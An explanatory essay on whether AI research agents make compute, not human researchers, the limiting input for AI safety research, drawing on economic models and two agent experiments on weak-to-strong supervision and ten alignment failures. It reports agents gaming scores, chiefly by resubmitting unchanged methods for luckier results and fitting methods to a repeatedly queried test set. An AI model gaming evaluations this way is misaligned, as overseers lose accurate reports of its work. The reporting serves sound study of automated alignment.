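# Whether AI research agents make compute, not researchers, the limit on AI safety work

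## The claim that compute can stand in for safety researchers

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A central branch, alignment research, aims to build systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, and the usual complaint was that too few had the skills for it. Language models can now do some of it. An AI research agent is a language model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports results over hours or days with little human help. Agents run on computer chips, so anyone who can buy or rent more chips can run more agents. Some researchers and funders infer that compute (computing power, and the money that buys it) can stand in for scarce safety researchers, and that the supply of compute will then limit how fast the field progresses.

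### What alignment researchers do, and why their time is scarce

A researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief, first has to decide whether the problem deserves several months and which question about it to ask. The researcher then chooses a measure, such as the share of factual questions on which the model drops a correct answer after the user objects. The work after that is mostly engineering. The researcher writes code to retrain the model, runs the training and the test, finds a bug, and repeats the process. If the score improves, somebody has to interpret it, because a model that never gave in to anyone would score perfectly but be useless whenever the user was right. Somebody also has to decide how far to trust the result on models and conversations that the test did not cover.

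Engineering takes most of a safety researcher's hours. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a set of profiles written before capable agents arrived, describes one researcher who spent about six hours of an experimental day coding, one reading and one or two in conversation. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez writes as a supervisor and puts 70% of the weight in judging a collaborator on getting ideas to work quickly and 20% on steering the project. Perez also advises that experiments finish within about 16 hours, so that a researcher can start one in the evening, read the result in the morning and write the next one during the day.

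Those weights describe what makes a good collaborator, though, and are a poor guide to which part of the work is hard. Perez often sets the direction for newcomers, so they don't have to choose it themselves. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) considers designing benchmarks and metrics often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, even though researchers usually do it alongside the experiments.

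A field's bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input that would add the most progress per extra dollar spent on it, given the current supply of the other inputs. For example, a team with idle chips and a long list of untried ideas needs more people, but if its researchers already wait a week for chips, another hire would only lengthen the queue, and the team needs more compute.

Alignment researchers have mostly described their teams as short of people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that they had far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. This shortage is odd because plenty of people want the jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, and many of those programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.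 MATS, which runs one such program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations lacked senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality drops. The hardest skill to find was research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

"Researcher time" covers at least two things, hours of execution and hours of experienced judgment, which may not be equally scarce. In the MATS interviews, organizations still strongly preferred people who execute experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but most of the technical organizations expected people who open up new agendas to become more valuable within two years. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck is turning a vague worry into a precise question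 and deciding which directions matter, rather than execution. It reports that three of the five agendas in which Africa's team had a stake had not yet found the right precise questions. That is one team's impression, and the MATS report synthesizes interviews without giving counts, but both come from people who had to decide whom to hire or fund.

### Two uses of compute

Compute enters alignment research in two ways, and the case for buying it looks different for each.

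Inference compute is the computing power that runs the agents, so paying for it takes the place of paying a researcher's salary. Experiment compute trains and tests the models under study. Human researchers need it as much as agents do, so it does not substitute for their labor.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a set-up that used compute both to run agents and to run their experiments. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in inference, compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid its human researchers. The $4 excludes the training for each method an agent tried, about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Wen and colleagues give a higher figure for their own agents, about $22 an hour, but it covers the experiments as well as the inference. The inference cost alone is the right figure to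 compare with salaries, though a project's budget also has to include the experiments.

The models in these experiments were small, so the experiments cost little. For questions about large models, compute can become the limit. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, notes that a safety method that depends on training at scale may be delayed by a shortage of chips or a company's reluctance to release them, however much cognitive labor is available. Wehner (2026), in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, makes the general point that extra labor speeds up a field less when compute already limits it, though more labor might also get more out of the same compute through better-designed experiments or more efficient training.

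### History of the idea

The idea predates AI agents that could carry it out. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed that the field aim for a minimal viable product, an AI system just capable and just aligned enough to speed up the alignment of its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. People could then pick out its good proposals, since judging an idea is often easier than having one. Leike thought that talent was the main bottleneck and that automation would let organizations convert compute, and therefore capital, into alignment progress. He conceded that a system good at this might be very close to one that speeds up AI development in general. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an early critique, took this concern further and argued that product incentives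 would probably push companies to use such tools on everything.

OpenAI turned the proposal into a program in July 2023. Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever were to lead a Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years. The team would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do the remaining work. The company pledged a fifth of the compute it had already secured. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike spoke of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week.

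In 2025, Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, distinguished two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, an AI carries out a procedure that people have designed. For example, a team that knows how to attack a model's safeguards can have agents run the same kinds of attack thousands of times and then build new variants, while people supply most of the concepts. In research automation, the AI also supplies the ideas. Hobbhahn expected this to come gradually. Agents would first manage a well-scoped project for 30 minutes, with mostly useless ideas, and then for four hours, with hit-and-miss ones. Later they would work for eight hours or more, even on loosely defined projects, and eventually for months, with ideas as good as a top researcher's. He thought many pipelines were already ready for automation but was much more skeptical about automating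 research.

Money spent on a pipeline scales up a procedure that somebody has already worked out, and it stops being useful when the procedure does. Only research automation would replace the person who invents the next procedure. Hobbhahn nonetheless saw a lot of room for spending on pipelines. He asked which safety method could absorb $1 billion of compute and return predictable gains, and later, in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he urged funders to pay for work that could scale to a budget of that order.

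Four years after the original proposal, Wen and colleagues, including Leike, who is now at Anthropic, used almost the same language to announce an agent that "turns compute into alignment progress", which they call an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. Their nine agents came up with their own methods, which makes this research automation in Hobbhahn's sense, and each worked for nearly ninety hours, well beyond his four-hour stage. But people had scoped the problem very tightly by choosing the models and data and fixing a score that a computer could calculate. Such a task is outcome-gradable, and Wen and colleagues say that most of today's alignment research is not. The experiment is therefore ahead of Hobbhahn's schedule on duration but provides little evidence about the loosely defined projects he put in the later stages.

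The plan is now close to orthodoxy. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as increasingly important for safety research to keep pace with AI that helps build itself. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues believe the plan could end in catastrophe even if the agents don't sabotage it, but they still describe it as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

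### The argument in five premises

No single author makes the full argument that cheap agents would leave compute as the limit on safety work. The following version combines steps from these sources.

1. Researcher time limits safety progress. Worthwhile projects go undone because nobody is free to do them.
2. Agents can do much of what researchers do, including some of the inventing.
3. Money can buy agents in quantity. A second agent costs what the first did, and nobody has to train it for years.
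4. The work that agents cannot do does not cap the total. People can get through what remains without holding up the rest.
5. Compute is then the scarcest input. No other shortage, of data or access or trustworthy measures, takes hold first.

If all five hold, a funder who wants more safety research should spend the next dollar on compute rather than on salaries.

The strongest form of the argument accepts that people will keep choosing problems and checking results for some time, but holds that these tasks are small compared with the research itself, so agents need not be as good as the best researchers. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. They also question how much taste is needed when agents can try many directions at once and keep what works, since a crude search over a hundred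 ideas may beat an expert's choice of three. In principle, they say, thousands of agents working in parallel could do months of human research in hours.

A bootstrapping step extends the strong form of the claim beyond problems that a computer can easily score. Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. A general solution would help people supervise AI on work that no computer can score. Compute spent on gradable problems would then enlarge the set of problems on which compute is useful, and the cap denied in premise 4 would keep rising.

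Premises 1 and 2 can both be true, but of different kinds of work. If the scarce input is experienced judgment, as Africa believes, and agents supply execution, then researcher time does limit progress and agents do perform much of what researchers do, but the extra agents relieve a shortage of execution, which was not what limited progress. The argument then depends on premise 4. Defenders can reply that judgment and execution compete for the same researchers' time. Wen and colleagues argue that an hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour lost to the vaguer and riskier bets that most need human judgment. That is a fair reply, but it supports a more modest conclusion than the one defenders need.

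Premise 5 can also be false when the other four are true. Hobbhahn lists things that fast cognitive labor would hardly speed up, such as physical security, organizational habits and internal company politics. If premise 5 is true, it still matters whether compute runs short for inference or for experiments. Inference looks cheap at $4 an hour, but a thousand agents that each need a chip for experiments could be expensive. Some economic work already treats safety research as something compute can produce. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its chips among safety research, capability research and customers, and asks which of the other two should give up chips when safety needs more. That is the right question only if giving safety research more chips produces more safety knowledge.

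The claim that agents make researchers more productive is weaker than the claim that compute can stand in for them, though the two are easy to confuse. frmsaul (2026) defends a similar claim to the weaker one in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. Agents take over the tasks that have a metric to improve, which frees people to build threat models, design new metrics and puzzle over surprising results. Few people dispute that this is possible, but human time is still the bottleneck, and the productivity gain is limited. A researcher who codes for six hours of an eight-hour day and hands all of it to agents has eight hours for everything else instead of two. This fourfold gain is large, but it happens only once, because the researcher has no coding time left for more compute to free.

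A funder would also spend differently depending on which claim is true. If agents mainly raise productivity, each good researcher is worth more, and it makes sense to hire more of them and give them generous compute budgets. MATS found organizations already leaning that way, expecting less demand for junior technical execution and more for taste and strategic judgment. If the strong claim is true, salaries are a worse use of money than compute. Both claims predict that agents can beat people at a task, so an experiment showing this can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require holding the number of researchers fixed, continuing to add compute, and seeing whether useful safety results keep coming at anything like the same rate.

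## How far one research input can replace another

Adding compute without adding researchers is like a mill buying looms without hiring weavers. The mill gets some extra cloth, and how much depends on whether one weaver can mind several looms. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, adding one input while the other stays fixed soon stops helping.

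### Labor and experiment compute

The usual formula is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [aL^r + (1−a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output per year, L is labor (including agents if they can do the same work as people), and K is experiment compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters relative to compute. If a lab starts with L = K = 1 and divides its budget to maximize output, a is also the share it spends on labor. The exponent r determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1−r), so r = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5 and r = 0.5 gives 2. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas form, which has an elasticity of 1.

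Suppose that a = 0.5 and that the lab keeps its chips at K = 1 while it adds labor.

| Labor (L) | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |

At elasticity 0.5 and L = 100, the labor term is 0.5/100 = 0.005 and the compute term is 0.5. Their sum is 0.505, and output is 1 divided by that sum, or 1.98. More labor shrinks only the labor term, so output never passes 2. At elasticity 2, the labor term is half the square root of 100, or 5. Adding 0.5 for compute and squaring the sum gives an output of 30.25.

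For a funder, "buy compute" could mean buying agents, which raises L, or buying chips for experiments, which raises K. Which purchase raises output more depends on the elasticity. For the lab that already has L = 100, at elasticity 0.5, another 10% of labor raises output by less than 0.1%, while another 10% of experiment compute raises it by 9.9%. At elasticity 2, the figures are 9.1% for labor and 0.9% for experiment compute. A comparison per dollar would also need prices. So if the elasticity is low, experiment compute is the kind of compute that limits the lab's research, and a thousand extra agents would add almost nothing to its output.

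### When agents can do only some of the tasks

The formula treats an hour of an agent's work as interchangeable with an hour of a person's. While that is false, it helps to think of research as a set of tasks instead. Say agents take over a share s of the work and do it v times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old pace. If the steps follow one another, a project that used to take a year now takes (1−s) + s/v years, and the speedup is

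1 / ((1−s) + s/v)

This is Amdahl's law, formulated in 1967 for computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the work too novel to do without human thought is the serial part that caps the speedup.

If agents do 80% of the work at 10 times human speed, the project goes 3.6 times faster. At 100 times human speed it goes 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than 5 times faster. With agents at 100 times human speed, the human tasks take up 96% of the remaining time. Doubling the agents' speed again would make the project about 2% faster, while cutting the human share of the work from 20% to 10% would make it nearly twice as fast. In this example, human judgment becomes the constraint even though there is no shortage of compute.

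A funder who pays for more agent hours mostly gets a higher v. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the difference between efficiency and capability with two parameters, one for how much better technology raises the research that each unit of compute yields and one for how much it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Buying more copies of today's agent does little to shrink that share, which mainly requires a better agent. The exception is tasks with an automatic score, where many attempts can succeed even if a single attempt nearly always fails.

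The formula is crude, and people have objected to it from both sides. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses it to show that in hardware design, if a stage takes 20% of the total time, making it 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. But the paper warns that real workflows are not serial. A researcher can judge one project while agents run the next three. This raises the number of projects finished per year, but the researcher's time still limits it. If each project needs a full day of a senior researcher's attention, that researcher can finish at most a couple of hundred a year, however many agents are running.

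A better objection is that people change what they do when part of their work gets easier. *The Novelty Bottleneck* uses Gustafson's law, a reply to Amdahl's law, to argue that a group can use its agents to take on more routine problems in the same time, instead of doing a fixed job faster. A team that used to test three variants of a training method can test a hundred. The extra results are worth something, but probably less than the team would gain by expanding all its work by the same factor.

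Agents can also create work for people. If reading and checking the agents' output takes a tenth of the time the original project took, the human share rises from 20% to 30% of that time, and the maximum speedup falls from 5x to 3.3x.

### Estimates for AI research in general

The few people who have tried to measure the elasticity for AI research wanted to know whether AI systems that improve AI algorithms could set off a "software intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration with no new hardware. If labor and compute are poor substitutes, a large number of AI systems doing research would run out of chips for experiments, and the acceleration would die out.

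Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how companies' ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. They used wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and computing budgets for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured compute in raw operations and −0.10 when they measured it in experiments close to the size of the largest current models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

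Both answers come from the same spending by the companies. Over the decade, a unit of computation got much cheaper relative to an hour of a researcher's time, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When a firm buys so much more of the cheaper input that the input's share of the budget rises, it is treating the two as substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that one experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, even as each operation got cheaper. If the price of compute is the price of such an experiment, the companies were spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as a firm does when it can't easily replace that input with the other.

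Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first estimate, which is that adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the answer if raw compute were the correct measure. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute is priced, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1. But the second estimate rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute from a single press report and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they concede that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

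Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), published a few months before those estimates, argued against a low elasticity. Davidson was answering researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, who had used an elasticity of 0.7 taken from American manufacturing. With a = 0.5, that elasticity caps progress at about six times its present speed. Davidson found such a low cap implausible for AI research, where abundant labor could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the software. The manufacturing data also cover cases in which workers did not become smarter or faster and the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude.

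Davidson also responded to the frontier-experiment measure. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and he thinks it didn't. This is a good argument, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* weakens it. Much of the measured progress may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scale. If so, larger training runs would have kept measured progress up even as experiments became scarcer, and a lab limited to small runs could easily miss the next such innovation.

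Davidson guesses that r lies between −0.2 and 0, which is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The two ends of this range differ enormously in the long run, because r = −0.2 implies a ceiling of 32 times present speed and r = 0 implies none. They are much closer for a hundredfold increase in labor, which multiplies output by about 6 at r = −0.2 and 10 at r = 0, compared with about 4 at the manufacturing value. All three increases are well short of a hundredfold. A safety funder thinking about the next few years can mostly ignore the argument over the long-run ceiling.

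The weight a also matters. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that frontier labs spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. With an elasticity of 1, labor then has an exponent of one-third, so a hundredfold increase in labor raises output only 4.6 times.

The latest paper to assess the 2025 estimates, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), calls them inconclusive, and its co-authors include both Whitfill and Wu. They would like labs to randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute each team gets, then measure what each produces. As less expensive options, they suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. They also cite a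 July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently believes that more agent labor is worth compute that could have run experiments, though the starting share was probably tiny.

### How much experiment compute safety research needs

All these estimates concern companies trying to make AI more capable, and safety research may be different. A common view is that it needs far less experiment compute. Some of it is theory and needs none. Much of the rest uses small or older models. Wen and colleagues, for example, chose models with half a billion and four billion parameters, partly to keep each training run under two hours. If safety research has spare compute but too little labor, adding many cheap agents should speed it up more than it speeds up capabilities research.

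But that view is mostly about the weight a, and people often use it as if it were about the elasticity. If a field spends 90% of its budget on labor, so that a = 0.9, and the elasticity stays at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labor raises output 9.2 times instead of 1.98 times. Still, extra labor alone can never raise output more than 10 times. A field that gets by with few chips today because it has few researchers may need many more chips once each researcher has fifty agents training models.

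Needing more chips is not much of a problem for small experiments. If chips take up a tenth of the budget, doubling them costs a tenth more, and a nonprofit can rent another hundred without anyone's permission, as long as capabilities research hasn't bid up the price. It becomes a problem when the experiment has to be large. Some behavior, such as competent deception, may not appear in weak models, and a scheme for supervising a model that might work against its overseers is hard to test on one too weak to try. Another example is Anthropic's 2024 search of Claude 3 Sonnet for features, the internal patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers expected that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model had.

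A method developed on small models also has to work on large ones, and the evidence on this from 2026 is mixed. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw the needed signal out of the larger model, and they tried only one way of doing it, so this is weak evidence that such ideas don't transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods from Chen and colleagues' agents did carry over to models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but the largest commercial models are far more than 4.7 times the size of those in these experiments.

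Safety research probably has no single elasticity of substitution. In theoretical work, an agent can replace a lot of experiment compute, and in small-model work it can at least share cheap chips with many other agents. Finding out whether a training method works at the frontier requires running it there. Studying a finished frontier model falls in between, because it takes little training compute but requires access to the model, which may not be for sale.

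### Whether parallel researchers add up

The CES formula also assumes that a hundred researchers supply a hundred times the labor of one. In alignment, that may be wrong even for people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, has argued that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each skilled newcomer with their own vision pursue a new direction and hardly speed up anyone else. Support staff and the occasional like-minded colleague might make one such person twice as fast. In his toy model, every visionary's path leads to a solution after 30 years of study, so the field reaches a solution 30 years after the first visionary starts, even if it recruits more of them.

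Soares concedes that real paths differ in length, so adding people helps somewhat because one of them may be on a short path. His explanation is that the space of ideas is vast and people with a useful intuition about it are rare and far apart. Economists who model research allow for a milder form of the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability* includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, under which doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work.

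Agents should have two advantages over Soares's visionaries. They can work faster than people, which shortens the 30 years except for the time spent waiting for experiments, and they can read everything their colleagues find and readily build on it. Soares's researchers fail to combine their efforts because they are too different from one another, but copies of one model have the opposite problem, because they tend to have the same ideas. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents that shared findings and code through a forum, and without further guidance the agents soon converged on a few approaches. When people gave each agent a different starting direction, the group progressed faster and ended with a better score.

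Later experiments leave it unclear how much of the remedy has to come from people. Chen and colleagues used a newer model and found that starting from human-written ideas did not improve their agents' results. Perhaps the directions in the earlier experiment helped because they were spread out, not because humans had chosen them. If so, a program could spread out the directions instead.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of group size in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents 12 long tasks, ranging from fast chip code to formal proofs, each with a program that scored every attempt. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 50 agents got between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 agents got. Simple statistics explain most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is roughly the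 average plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which grows very slowly. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the expected best by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7.

Letting agents share work through a forum helped up to a point. Ten teams of ten, each with its own forum, scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents. On the hardest task, a formal proof, the best separate agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. Agents copy success quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. In a large team, this copying ends the search too early. The evidence on the largest teams is thin, with one to five runs per size.

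More time didn't substitute for more agents either. On one task, the average score of a lone agent rose from 52.0 after six hours to only 52.7 after twelve, so running two agents for six hours was a better use of the same twelve agent-hours. This matters for Soares's argument, because running an agent for longer won't solve a problem that needs 30 years of continuous thought if the agent stops making progress after a few hours. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found the same plateau in groups of four agents, even when they communicated. Making the agents periodically discard their working history helped them keep improving. Of the paper's four tasks, the one most like AI research was improving the training of a small language model, and running agents in parallel brought no gain on it.

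How agents are organized seems to matter about as much as how many there are. Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse under a manager agent that assigned the work, because the workers had to wait for it and could not communicate with one another. But *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that a leader helped when it gave agents specialized roles and they kept sharing results. When the task was to speed up chip code, this arrangement beat both independent exploration and sharing alone in every comparison. The two findings are compatible if the manager in the first case did harm by cutting off communication between workers.

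The best evidence that parallel agents can solve a deep problem comes from mathematics. OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and according to *Avalon-M1* (2026) the group that found the proof had around ten thousand agents running at once. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Soares's claim. But OpenAI's researchers decided which variant of the problem each group would attack, moved agents between problems and carried insights from one group to another. Nobody tried a single agent for comparison, so it's impossible to say how much using ten thousand helped. In the largest controlled comparison that *Avalon-M1* cites, Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents on day-long tasks, and scores kept rising as teams grew, but by less and less.

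Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose results can be scored automatically. Wang and colleagues note that without an automatic score, picking the best team would be a separate problem. Soares was talking about research directions, which have no such score. A thousand agents could propose a thousand directions by tomorrow, but someone would then have to read the proposals and decide which one to pursue for the next year.

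## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship program provide most of the evidence on how agents compare with people at alignment research. Wen and colleagues published the first in April 2026, and Chen and colleagues published the second in August. Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both. In each study, people picked a problem with an automatic score, and the agents tried to beat what human researchers had achieved on it. Most alignment problems have no such score, so the results come from the part of the field where agents ought to do best.

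### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

The first study is about weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for training AI systems too capable for people to judge their work reliably. Researchers can't test that directly yet, so they use a small model in place of the people. This weak teacher labels a set of training examples and gets many wrong. A larger model, the strong student, then learns from those labels. The student might just copy the teacher's mistakes, but it may already be capable of doing the task better than the teacher, in which case even poor labels could be enough to bring out that ability.

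The measure of success is "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student would get after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and gets 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

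In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method used only the labels the teacher was confident about, and another trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. The researchers' best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace, the code for the existing methods, and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the workspaces. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. After five days and 800 agent-hours in total, the best method had a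 PGR of 0.97.

The agents' work cost about $18,000 for inference and model training, or $22 per agent-hour. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800 before computing costs. The agents cost about as much as the people and scored far higher.

Some of the agents' methods were unlike what people might have tried. In one, called Overlap Density, an agent examined the strong model's internal representation of each training example and kept the half whose labels fitted that representation best, for instance because similar examples had the same label. This method reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues describe it as alien, though they found most of the other ideas simple and intuitive. They also report that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which somewhat supports their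 doubts about how much taste matters.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates the agents' advantage. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones and combine them. The agents worked several times as many hours. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, which let them adapt their methods to the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. If the agents' methods were tested on new questions, their score would probably be lower.

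A better test is whether the methods work on tasks the agents never practiced on. Wen and colleagues took two of the best methods from the chat task and applied them to judging solutions to math problems and to coding problems. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The second scored 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code than for math.

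The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. That method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and corrects the label using the stronger model's preferences. On Anthropic's production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer on one attempt. Nobody has reported trying the method with a PGR of 0.97 at that scale.

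### Ten alignment failures

In the second study, agents had to fix bad behavior in a model. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model is processing). For each failure, they picked a model with between two and seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

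For each failure, four agents first read the research literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored the outcome.

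The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product, so an agent gained little by doing well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% of the gaps would score about 20%, while the ordinary average would be about 60%. A method that left one benchmark unimproved would score zero.

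Using several benchmarks was essential. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that when a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%).

With the full set of benchmarks, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tested the fixes with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to draw out bad behavior over several turns and another rates the result. The fixes helped for almost every failure and conversation length. Nobody had used Petri to choose among these methods, so this is the best evidence that they changed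 how the models behave and didn't just raise benchmark scores.

Scores on a test of following instructions fell with the fixes for all ten failures, although Anthropic says the fixes improved benchmark scores without degrading capabilities. For five of the failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points out of 100. These methods passed the study's capability check because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but chance can't easily explain all ten.

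It's also unclear how much the long search improved behavior. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit, which rates behavior from 1 to 10 (higher is worse), on methods from different places on the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the middling method improved behavior about as much as the winner did. The benchmarks may have stopped tracking behavior at that point, or the small models may have had little left to gain. With so few methods audited, Chen and colleagues can't rule out slow but steady gains. But if the pattern is general, running more attempts will keep raising leaderboard scores for some time after it stops making the model much safer.

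The agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from those 39. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The rate includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught. Wen and colleagues also disqualified entries from agents that had gamed the score, but they give no rate.

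### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a training method, including its data and objective, and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

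The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Their search took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. That average includes three failures on which no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the search took 8.6 hours on average.

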